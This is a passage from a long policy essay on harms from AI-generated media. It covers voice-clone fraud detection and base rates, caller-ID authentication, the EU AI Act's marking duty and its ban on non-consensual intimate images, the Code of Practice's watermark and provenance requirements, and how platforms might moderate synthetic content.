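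A watermark also has to remain detectable during the call, and the father's phone has to check for it. It is more useful afterwards, for tracing the fraudster from a recording of the call.

### Synthetic voices in a million calls

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 phone calls are frauds with a cloned voice. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other calls. It raises

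*0.95 × 100 = 95* true alarms and *0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999* false ones.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. If a phone company blocked every flagged call, it would cut off about 105 innocent callers for each fraudster. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which the Podonos leaders achieved on studio clips, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 9% of all alarms would be correct.

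Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would not separate fraudulent calls from lawful ones, because synthetic voices also have lawful uses. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) lists accessibility tools, virtual assistants and creative work among the uses of AI voices. Suppose that a million calls include 100 frauds that use synthetic voices, 400 frauds by human impostors, and 5,000 lawful calls that use synthetic voices, for instance to confirm a dental appointment or to speak for someone who has lost her speech. The detector would flag 5,100 calls, of which only 100, or about 2%, are frauds. It would miss all 400 calls by human impostors, which make up four-fifths of the fraud.

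A detector can be more useful if it judges only calls selected by what is said in them. In the original example, suppose that only 2,000 of the million calls ask for money, and that all 100 frauds are among them. Run on those 2,000 calls, the same detector would raise 95 true alarms and 19 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be correct. A bank could similarly run a detector only on calls that request a large transfer. A person or software must listen to the calls to select them, which is easier to justify for a bank's own lines than for everyone's private conversations.

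### Calling back and checking the number

Recognising a voice does not establish who is speaking. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes detecting that a recording is artificial from deciding whether it sounds like a particular person, and notes that listeners can associate synthetic speech with someone who never said the words. A good clone of a finance chief's voice closely matches the original, so a company that verifies callers by voice has a serious problem.

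The simplest alternative is to hang up and call the person on a number already known to be theirs. The FTC similarly tells people who get toll messages to contact the toll agency through a number or website they know is real, rather than the details in the text. The Arup employee could have called the finance chief on a number from the company directory. Calling back works equally well against a cloned voice, a human mimic and a forged email. It is also fair to people who use synthetic voices lawfully, such as a daughter who speaks through a computer, because they can still answer their own phones.

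Calling back has weaknesses, too. The real person may not answer, or the call may reach a fraudster who has taken over their phone number. Callers who claim to have kidnapped a relative frighten people into staying on the line, though someone else in the room can call the relative. Families can also agree on a code word, which a fraudster can't give unless they have learned it. If a company requires a call-back and a second person's approval for every large transfer, junior staff don't have to decide whether to doubt their boss. These measures don't protect a company from a real finance director who is stealing from it.

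*Caller-ID authentication* automates part of the check. Under the American system, STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company where a call starts signs a statement about the number, and the recipient's phone company verifies the signature. The highest of the three grades means the originating company knows its customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. This makes it harder to display a bank's number while calling from somewhere else.

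The system depends on honest and careful phone companies. The FCC accused Lingo of giving the Biden calls the highest grade even though the number they displayed belonged to someone else, and the settlement required Lingo to follow the authentication rules strictly. The signature covers only the number, not the speaker, so a fraudster can call from a phone registered in his own name, get a valid signature and claim to be a relative who has borrowed a stranger's phone. The signature may also be lost when a call crosses older networks. *CallShield* (2026) instead authenticates the caller over the call's audio.

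A check can still help after the money has gone. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop transfers worth $1.16 billion and froze $679 million (58%), according to PPC Land. Banks have the best chance of freezing a payment before the thieves move it on, so a call to head office the same afternoon is far more likely to help than one a week later.

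## The EU AI Act: a duty to mark and a ban on the same date

The EU's AI Act required companies that already had AI generators on the European market to be marking the output as AI-made by 2 December 2026. On the same date, a ban began to apply to AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Marking addresses provenance-defined harm, but it would not remove the harm that the ban addresses.

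The official reasons for the two rules differ in the same way. The European Commission presents the marking and labelling duties as a response to "risks of deception and manipulation". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) later added the ban, amending the Act in July. Its preamble describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and cites the victims' dignity, autonomy and private life, reasons that apply whether or not viewers believe the images are real.

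A company that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7%, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

### Marking and disclosure under Article 50

Article 50 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets separate duties for *providers*, which put an AI system on the market under their own name, and *deployers*, which use one for anything beyond purely personal purposes.

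Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. The duty covers a picture of a cat as well as a fake of a head of government, so nobody has to decide which outputs are dangerous before marking them. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in are exempt, which should spare photographers the kind of label Meta's users complained about. The four-month extension to 2 December applied only to marking, and only for systems on the market before August.

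Deployers must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deep fake. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, they only need to disclose in a way that doesn't spoil the work, which a film could do in its opening credits. This is a much lighter requirement than California's disclaimer for parody, which would have filled the screen in many videos.

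The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. This leaves a large gap in the duty to label. A man who makes a fake video of his neighbour for his own amusement seems to have no duty to label it, though the provider of the software still has to mark the file.

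### The ban on intimate material

The new ban in Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio and similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depicting that person in sexually explicit activity. It applies only if the person has not explicitly consented to the material's generation or manipulation.

The EU rule requires consent to the *generation* of an image, which is stricter than the requirement in the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns publication. A nudification site therefore breaks the EU rule when it supplies its service, even if its customers never show the pictures to anyone. The consent must also be specific and informed, so a woman who once posted a nude photograph of herself has not consented to a generated one.

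Under the preamble, a depiction is "realistic" if the person's face, voice or body appears in a credible, lifelike way, even if the scene around them does not. A lifelike nude of a real woman standing on the Moon would qualify, although no viewer could think that the event took place. Physically impossible bodies would not qualify, nor would cartoons of recognisable people, which the American laws also omit. The test depends on what the picture looks like and has no exception for labelled pictures.

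The intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The European Union expressly left out partial nudity that reveals none of these, so the ban would not have covered many of the bikini pictures Grok made in January, even though they helped prompt the public outcry. The ban also doesn't cover brightening an existing intimate photograph or changing its background, because neither edit exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity shown.

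CSAM has its own clause, Article 5(1)(bb), which uses the definition in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The clause applies regardless of consent, and the preamble includes wholly synthetic material. One reason given there is that such material may normalise sexual violence against children, though the American judges in *Anderegg* found the research on this inconclusive. The clause makes an exception where national law recognises a right to handle the material. Police can rely on this exception, as can testers who check whether a system's safeguards work. Without it, a developer might have to choose between breaking the law and releasing an untested generator.

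A user breaks either ban only by using a system to make the forbidden material on purpose. But the Act puts this prohibition on deployers, so the former classmate who makes nude images from a woman's holiday photographs for private reasons again seems to fall outside it. His conduct is left to criminal law. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise the sharing of such images by June 2027, at least where serious harm is likely.

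### Intended purpose and missing safeguards

Almost any capable image model could produce a nude, so a ban on every system with that ability would cover most of the industry. Paragraph 1a of Article 5 therefore limits the ban on providers to two situations.

In the first case, making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so an advertisement offering to "undress anyone" is nearly conclusive evidence. A service for making intimate images can still be lawful, but according to the preamble it should collect reliable proof that the person depicted has agreed.

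In the second situation, which concerns general-purpose generators, a regulator has to establish that the forbidden output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification. The regulator also has to establish that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A single freak image would not meet the first condition, but a prompt that works for thousands of users would, and the provider would then have to defend its safeguards.

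The preamble lists measures that could serve as safeguards:

- removing unsuitable material from the training data and training the model to refuse;
- checking prompts and controlling what the system puts out;
- classifying and filtering content;
- restricting uses, detecting abuse and acting on complaints.

The list is not exhaustive, but it makes sense that it leaves out watermarks and labels, because neither would stop the system from making the picture.

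It is less clear how good the safeguards must be. The article requires them to prevent the output "reliably", while the preamble also allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If users sent a generator a million requests for forbidden images and its filters stopped 99% of them, it would still make 10,000 images. That may be the best current methods can do, and the preamble measures adequacy against the state of the art, but each image could show a real person. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether such a system complies.

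This problem is harder for open models. The Act's general exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to systems covered by Article 5 or Article 50, as Osborne Clarke's text confirms, but a company can't add a filter to copies of its model that people have already downloaded. The preamble partly addresses this by limiting the expected corrections to those that are reasonable given how the provider released the system.

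Enforcement began slowly, even against obvious targets. On the afternoon of 2 December, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, as reported by NewsIreland.EU. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research and used it to criticise the Commission. The research covers the ban's first day, so it is weak evidence about how the ban will work in a year, but it shows that the operators had not shut down in advance despite four months' notice.

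The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools. This is a sensible start, because app stores and advertising networks are easier to reach than an anonymous operator abroad. The Commission also supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok in X. The EU starts its assessment of such systems with the platforms' own risk reports, but none of X's three annual reports had mentioned Grok as a risk.

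### "Deep fake" and forbidden image

The Act defines a deep fake as an image, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles something that exists, such as a person, place or event, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This includes a convincing AI-made video of a real bridge collapsing, even if no people appear in it.

The Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 widened this somewhat. *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), a summary by the trade association European Outdoor Group, reports that the guidelines extend to digital replicas and to subjects that could plausibly exist, and that false appearance is to be judged in context. A court might not accept "plausibly existing" as a reading of "existing", and guidelines can't change the Act's wording. Judging appearance in context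 is easier to justify, because whether something deceives people depends partly on where they encounter it.

The table applies the two definitions to outputs that a company makes with AI and publishes. It assumes that the setting reveals the fake only in the Moon picture.

| Output | Deep fake to disclose? | Within the intimate-image ban? |
|---|---|---|
| A lifelike video of a real bridge collapsing, which never happened | Yes | No |
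| A lifelike nude of a real woman, without her consent | Yes | Yes |
| The same nude, with her explicit consent | Yes | No |
| A lifelike nude of her on the Moon, without her consent | Doubtful | Yes |
| A lifelike picture of her in an ordinary bikini, without her consent | Yes | No |
| A crude nude cartoon of her | No | No |

Her consent changes the answer in the last column but doesn't affect the duty to disclose. Setting the picture on the Moon can affect that duty, because an absurd setting can prevent deception, but it doesn't change the answer in the last column, because the picture still shows her body.

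Meeting one rule does not excuse a breach of the other. A nudification site would still be illegal even if it watermarked every file and put an "AI" icon on every picture. Signatories to the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) also accept that labelling does not exempt them from rules in other laws on obtaining the consent of the people depicted.

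### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but gives engineers little guidance. Six independent experts wrote the Code to fill in the details, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged the Code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Other companies have to show regulators that their own methods are good enough.

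By 18 November the Code had 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, but not xAI, which makes Grok, or the image-generation company Midjourney.

The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires two layers of marking for most images, audio and video because they consider no single technique sufficient. The first is a digitally signed record in the file's metadata that states whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The Code names no product, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, thinks the only technology that meets the description is C2PA, the standard behind content credentials. The second layer is an invisible watermark in the content itself. Providers may add a third method, such as keeping fingerprints of everything their system makes, but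 they can't rely on it alone.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no mark, because current methods can't mark it reliably. That exempts most of the messages a fraudster would send and most of the one-sentence accusations that have led to defamation suits against chatbot companies.

Signatories must also supply a free detector for their marks. If the general public may see the output, the public must have access to the detector. Regulators, police, journalists and researchers can use it without volume limits. The detector could also help enforce the ban, though not against a nudification site that ignores both rules. If investigators collected 5,000 non-consensual nudes and found one company's watermark in 3,000 of them, they would have good evidence that the result was reproducible and that the company's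 safeguards were failing.

These detectors look for marks that the provider added. The Code treats synthetic-media detection, which it calls *forensic detection*, as optional. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's standards, and they let companies restrict its results to expert users. Audio detectors' results on real recordings support that caution.

A person with a suspicious file usually doesn't know which company's detector to try, and trying all of them creates a problem of its own. Suppose there are 50 separate detectors, each of which wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked files, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags a genuine photograph is

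*1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%*.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They can share one detection service, or add to each file a public "signpost" that directs software to the right detector, so that a checker runs one test instead of 50.

The section for deployers covers what people see. The label's main element is the letters "AI", and the Commission supplies free icons that add the word "generated" or "modified". In its user tests, people noticed and understood the icons with a word better than those without one. A label on a picture must be visible at first sight, without a click. An audio-only deep fake must open with a short spoken disclaimer or a distinctive sound that the public has learned to recognise. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the label indicates artificial origin, not trustworthiness. That is an accurate description of a process label, but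 viewers in the labelling experiments drew conclusions about trustworthiness anyway.

### Marks after publication

The Code sets no minimum score for these requirements. Providers must demonstrate "low error rates" and test their marks against compression, cropping, screenshots, printing, and deliberate attempts to remove or copy them. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers can use internal ones, so two companies could both report that their marks are robust after running quite different tests.

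Google's SynthID-Image is among the best-documented image watermarks. Gowal and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google had applied it to more than ten billion images and video frames. They compared a variant that Google offers to partners with other published methods, and found that it survived common edits better and affected the picture less. This is good evidence that watermarking works on a huge scale. But the researchers tested their own employer's product, the variant differs from the version Google uses in its services, and common edits are easier to survive than deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

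A contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024 set that harder challenge, and the winning team removed about 95% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images. The contest did not include SynthID, and newer watermarks may be harder to remove, but a skilled and determined person may still be able to remove them.

Signed records disappear much more easily, because many platforms strip them from uploads. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with content credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, in a notice in the description. The same month, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several major platforms, and only about 30% were labeled correctly. Both tests took place before Article 50 applied. They measured what platforms showed viewers, so a mark could have survived in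 a file that a platform failed to label.

The Code does little about this. It calls for providers to preserve existing metadata when someone feeds a marked file into their system, and to forbid customers from tampering with it. Platforms that sign are only "encouraged" to preserve the records on files that people upload, which in the Code means the measure is voluntary.

The cost of this omission is easy to underestimate. Suppose a watermark is still readable in 95% of files after upload, a signed record survives in 10%, and the two losses are independent. Both marks are then missing from

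*0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%* of files.

If platforms preserved 90% of the records, the share would fall to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, a ninefold improvement with the same watermark. The gain applies to accidental loss, since someone who sets out to remove one mark will probably remove the other too.

The two layers can also contradict each other. A file might carry a valid signed record that describes a photograph, while its pixels contain a watermark from an AI generator. Both checks succeed because each mark is checked separately. This can happen innocently, for example if a photographer uses AI to remove a lamp post, then saves the picture in a program that records the camera but not the edit. Someone can also cause it deliberately by signing a false record, or by copying a watermark onto a genuine picture to discredit it.

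Bontcheva and colleagues require a detector to report, where technically feasible, which kind of mark its result rests on, so a careful user could notice the conflict. They don't say which mark should prevail, and no general rule would be safe. If a detector always followed the watermark, a forger could discredit real photographs. If it always followed the record, it would accept any false claim that somebody had signed. The sensible response is to report "conflicting evidence" and then look for the original file or the person who made it.

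## What the cases share and what each tool is worth

When the marks on a file contradict each other, a checker has to look outside the file. A checker also has to do this for most of the harmful outputs in the earlier cases, even when every mark is correct. A file does not show whether the woman in a picture consented, whether the state sued a company, or whether the caller is the finance chief. The main exception is British law on child abuse images, under which whether a picture is illegal depends almost entirely on how it looks.

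In the table, "detector" means a synthetic-media detector and "classifier" means an output classifier.

| Case | Fact that makes it harmful | Does truthful disclosure cure it? | Is a label a defence? | Detector | Watermark | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake of an adult | It shows her body, and she did not consent | Mostly not | No in California; unclear under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Can rebut a belief that it is real | Can help trace the maker | Finds sexual images, not lack of consent |
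| Leaked intimate photograph | It is real, and she did not consent | No, it makes things worse | No; an AI label would be false | Nothing | Nothing | Finds sexual images, not lack of consent |
| Child abuse image | Abuse of a real child or, for synthetic images, what it shows | No | No | Helps police look for real victims | Can help trace the maker | Finds new images for review |
| Replica that deceives nobody | Use of a likeness without permission | No | No under the NO FAKES Act; yes in France | Separates replicas from real clips | Helps prove that a computer made it | Little |
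| Chatbot's false accusation | The claim is false | Only if it corrects the claim | It helped OpenAI in *Walters* but not Google in Munich | Nothing | Can link a long copied passage to a generator | Picks out accusations to check |
| Fake video of a candidate | She never said it | Mostly, though some influence remains | It can be, as in Minnesota | Flags AI-made fakes | Flags fakes from generators that add one | Finds posts about candidates |
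| Real footage with a false caption | It shows another time or place | Yes, if it gives the right ones | No; an AI label would be false | A correct "not AI" result can mislead | Nothing | Little |
| Cloned voice asking for money | The caller is someone else | Largely | An honest notice leaves no fraud | Flags lawful synthetic voices too | Fraudsters can avoid it | Picks out calls about money |

Disclosure helps when the damage comes from a false belief about origin, and the law mostly follows that pattern. France's rule on replicas is the clearest exception. Even for the candidate's video, a perfect detector would not be enough to tell whether it was harmful, since a campaign can use a copy of its own candidate's voice.

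### Realism and truth

Laws on sexual images often reject labels as a defence but still require the picture to look real. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) amended a law that lets people sue over computer-made material that realistically depicts them nude or in sexual conduct. A notice in the picture saying that the person took no part in it is not a defence. A deepfake pornography service also cannot protect itself by telling users not to make pictures of people without their consent.

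In sexual deepfake laws, realism means that the picture resembles a real body, while in election laws it means that the content could deceive people. Legislators who use a deception test for every kind of AI content will leave some victims unprotected. Fábrega and colleagues found ten bills that cover AI content only if it could pass for real, and they point out that this wording excludes sexual deepfakes that are obviously fake but still do serious harm.

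The words beside a picture can matter as much as its realism. Under the DEFIANCE Act, a U.S. congressional bill on sexual deepfakes, a person can be identifiable from information displayed with the image, such as a name in a caption. A classifier that analyzes only the image would miss that information.

Whether a claim is defamatory depends on whether it is true, regardless of who or what wrote it. *Moderating Synthetic Content* (Fisher, Howard and Kira, 2024) gives the example of a post saying that, according to geologists at Berkeley, people should eat at least one small rock a day. Readers see the same sentence and face the same risk whether the user made it up or copied it from a chatbot.

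A label could even make a false sentence more convincing. Fisher and colleagues note that developers train language models in ways that often make their output true, so readers may take "AI-generated" as a reason to believe a statement. People expect a video generator, by contrast, to show things that never happened. If this is right, an AI label is a poor remedy for a company like Wolf River, and it will become a worse one as chatbots get more accurate.

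### A platform with 100,000 images

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 images, of which 30,000 are AI-made. Among them are 200 non-consensual intimate images, 150 AI-made and 50 real.

A perfect synthetic-media detector flags all 30,000 AI-made images. Only 150 of these, or 0.5%, are non-consensual intimate images, and the detector does not flag the 50 non-consensual intimate images that are real. Improving the technology would not help, because the detector already makes no mistakes about which images are AI-made.

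Now suppose the platform uses a content classifier that catches 95% of the 200 harmful images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags

*0.95 × 200 + 0.01 × 99,800 = 190 + 998 = 1,188* images,

of which 16% are harmful. Moderators have far fewer images to review than with the detector, and they find 190 of the harmful ones instead of 150.

Even so, the classifier has not detected a lack of consent. Suppose 800 of the other images are intimate pictures that people shared willingly. They look just like the harmful ones, so the classifier flags 95% of them too, and they account for 760 of its 998 false alarms. Even a perfect classifier of intimate images would flag 1,000 pictures, 800 of them consensual.

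Knowing which pictures are AI-made could help moderators decide where to start. If AI made 200 of the 800 consensual pictures, then 150 of the 350 AI-made intimate images are harmful (43%), compared with 50 of the 650 real ones (8%). But a platform that removed only the AI-made images would delete 200 pictures that people had shared willingly and leave up the 50 harmful real ones.

Existing classifiers and tests also rely on what a picture shows. *SafeVision* (2025), an image-filtering system, has a category for "sexy" images that includes micro bikinis, naked bodies in clear water and suggestive cartoons. The category covers some pictures that the American laws on sexual deepfakes omit, but it ignores consent. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, has a sensible rule that judges should assess the visible content and context and not invent provenance, authenticity or missing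 facts, though consent is usually one of those missing facts.

Sometimes the person who posts a picture supplies evidence that it was shared without consent. *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* (2025) describes Reddit posts in which users wrote that the woman did not know about the post, asked others to identify her, or mentioned leaks and hacking. The researchers trained a classifier to find similar posts. It should catch posts with such remarks, but not pictures posted without comment.

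California instead makes the business produce the evidence. Its law presumes that a deepfake pornography service knew the person depicted had not consented, unless the service can show her express written consent in a signed, plain-language agreement that describes the material in general terms. This divides the burden fairly, because a service can ask for a signature before it makes a picture, while a victim can hardly prove that she never gave one.

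Child abuse images don't raise this difficulty. Ding and Suresh point out that a child's consent makes no difference in law, so platforms can use police databases of known illegal files. They criticise NIST and others for treating abuse images and intimate images of adults as one category, and for recommending methods that work better for abuse images.

### Two messages with the same words

A content classifier can't tell a true message from a false one when both use identical words. On a snowy evening, a head teacher might send parents a recorded message saying, "The school is closed tomorrow. Please keep your children at home." A week later, a pupil might clone her voice and send the same message when the school will be open the next day. If two of every 100 such messages are false, a program that reads only the words has to block all 100 or let the two false ones through.

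A synthetic-media detector might catch the pupil's message, but it would also flag the head teacher's if she had used an AI voice to send it in five languages. Parents need to know whether a message came from the school, and in both cases they can find out by checking the account that sent it. This check does not establish that the school is closed, since the head teacher could be mistaken. As with the million phone calls, the content is mainly useful for choosing which messages to check.

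### Three uses of provenance data

Provenance data can help someone decide whether an output is wrongful or find the person who made it, and it can help viewers judge the output. A mark that is useless for one of these purposes can be useful for another.

On the imaginary platform, a watermark does little to help moderators decide whether to remove an intimate image, because a woman's objection counts equally whether the picture is AI-made or real. But if 100 of the 150 AI-made images carry an identifier that leads to a customer account, investigators have 100 leads. Chandra (2024), in *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity*, judged provenance tools less promising against intimate images because victims also need legal recourse and a way to hold people accountable. Those needs are a good reason to doubt the value of labels, but they also support using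 identifiers, which can help investigators find the people responsible.

The order in which a platform uses its tools matters too. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts a signed identifier into each AI image when it is created. A classifier later examines the image together with the text beside it, because a caption can make a harmless picture harmful. The classifier scored 0.99 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The system checks the identifier only if the classifier finds a likely harm, and this provenance data then helps determine whom to investigate.

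Identifiers also threaten the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Susser and colleagues warn that a watermark tied to an account can be used for surveillance, especially in images and video, which can hold more information than text. Legal procedures can also expose people. The NO FAKES Act, the US Senate bill on replicas, would let a complainant obtain a subpoena ordering a platform to identify whoever posted a video. A court clerk would issue it if the paperwork was in order, so a satirist could lose her anonymity before any judge had considered whether her video was lawful.

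A watermark is weaker evidence of who made an image than it may seem. Fábrega and colleagues explain that most watermarks can be forged, because someone who collects enough marked images can learn to put the same mark on others. A company could also construct a key that appears to find its watermark in an image it did not make. Investigators should therefore check the generator's records before they accuse anyone.

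Some ways to trace people don't depend on AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1705* describes a bill that would require site operators to collect and verify an uploader's contact details before accepting sexually explicit material. This could help trace the people who posted the 50 real photographs, which no generator's watermark can do. But people who lawfully post pictures of themselves would also have to give up some anonymity.

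For viewers, provenance data has had mixed results, since labels on AI-made images reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones.

Some watermarks can also provide evidence about content. *Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection* (2026) describes one meant to show whether someone has edited an image to add violent or sexual content. If a woman's holiday photograph carried such a watermark, a platform could learn that a nude version had been altered. It still would not know whether she had asked for the alteration. The paper presents the tool as an aid to human moderators rather than a basis for automatic removal.

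### Rules that ignore how content was made

Since AI often makes no difference to the harm, platforms may not need separate rules for AI content. Fisher and colleagues argue that platforms should apply their existing rules to all posts, whether a person or a machine made them. They reject a complete ban on AI content because platforms can't reliably detect it and much of it is harmless or valuable. They support labels but consider them a very limited remedy, because dishonest users won't add them and some labelled material still does harm.

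They mainly criticize the special rules for synthetic or manipulated media that large platforms had adopted by 2024. They argue that it is arbitrary to treat a post more harshly because AI made it when an identical post made another way would have the same effects. Such rules also tend to be too narrow. Several covered only misleading material, although a hateful picture or an intimate deepfake can hurt people who know it is fake. To close every gap, a platform would have to write an AI version of every rule it has. It would be simpler to enforce its existing rules on misinformation, harassment, intimate images and hate speech.

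A label can still matter under rules of this kind. A fake recording of a politician discussing electoral fraud may no longer break a rule against misinformation if it is labeled, because listeners may take it as satire. An intimate deepfake would break the rules even with the same label.

The argument is convincing for content-defined harms. A rule against AI-made intimate images would not cover the 50 real photographs on the imaginary platform, and moderators would waste time trying to work out which pictures it did cover.

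Fraud depends heavily on where a message comes from, but rules against it are compatible with the position of Fisher and colleagues, who want platforms to disregard the technology, not the speaker. A rule against posing as someone's bank can treat a cloned voice and a human mimic alike, as the FTC's impersonation rule does. The platform still needs to know who is speaking to enforce the rule, so it can't ignore provenance entirely.

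An offence that applies only to AI may leave out human impersonators. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published a proposed amendment on AI impersonation that protects satire and parody if they clearly disclose that they are not authentic. The exception makes sense because an open imitation deceives nobody, but it would make equal sense in a law that also covered human impersonators.

Undisclosed authorship is harder to reconcile with the argument. An online group for widows might learn that a member who has posted kind and sensible messages for a year is a bot. No single message breaks a rule, and all of them would be welcome from another widow, but the members have good reason to feel cheated because a machine wrote the messages.

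Fisher and colleagues accept much of this. They recognise that people have an interest in genuine contact with other people, and they think a platform may ban bots, or allow them and remove those that don't declare themselves. They see these as rules about behaviour rather than content. They also argue that a bot has no right to free speech, so removing a harmful post by a bot is easier to justify than removing the same post by a person. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the claim that it makes no difference who or what is posting.

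### Duties that apply only to AI

Another reply is that AI differs in scale and traceability. Even if one AI image is no worse than an identical picture made by hand, an AI generator can produce millions within days, as Grok did. Every request to a hosted generator also passes through a company that can refuse it, mark the result and keep a record, which nobody can do for people who draw.

These facts justify special duties for the companies that supply generators, but not a different standard for removing posts. Fisher and colleagues can agree with this, since they think developers should install safeguards. The EU's ban on nudification tools takes the same approach, and California extends it to companies that keep a deepfake pornography service running, for example by hosting its website. If a company receives sufficient evidence of what the service does and doesn't stop supporting it within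 30 days, the law presumes that the company is aiding the service.

Watermarks can also help to measure the scale. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing wastewater for a disease, which shows how common an infection is in a town without testing each resident. Suppose that a watermark check recognises only 60% of the AI-made images on the imaginary platform and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 18,700 of the 100,000 images. If the platform knows both error rates, it can work out the true share of AI-made images:

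*(0.187 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01) = 0.30*.

The estimate is exactly right even though the check missed 12,000 AI-made images. It would be too low if the platform overlooked generators that add no watermark, and it doesn't measure how many of the images are harmful.

Duties to mark AI content are useful only if companies can carry them out. Fábrega and colleagues compared legislators' demands with what the technology can do and found a poor match. Of the 43 bills and laws they studied, 26 put the duty to disclose on the people who use AI, including those with the most reason to hide that use. Fourteen required providers to mark their output and, read literally, to mark all of it. That is impossible for very short answers. If someone asks a chatbot for a single vowel, the five possible replies leave no room for a hidden signal.

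Some bills also required the mark to record when the content was made. A text watermark can usually hold only a few bits, but identifying one minute in a year takes 20 bits. Only two of the 14 bills that called for hidden marks mentioned how to detect them, so under the other 12 a company could arguably comply with a mark that nobody can find. Seven bills banned removing marks, although ordinary image compression can remove them by accident and researchers have to remove them to test how strong they are.

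The study ended in January 2025, and 36 of the bills had failed, mostly when legislative sessions ended. Its findings are therefore better evidence of what legislators expected from watermarks than of current law. The EU's Code of Practice has since dealt with some of these problems by exempting very short texts and requiring free detectors.

Fábrega and colleagues also object that policymakers rarely explain how marking AI content would prevent the harms they cite, most of which people were causing long before AI. How the mark is supposed to prevent harm affects which kind of watermark a law should require. If the purpose is to trace people who make intimate images, the mark has to be hard to forge, because a forged mark could incriminate the wrong person. None of the 43 bills and laws mentions forgery.
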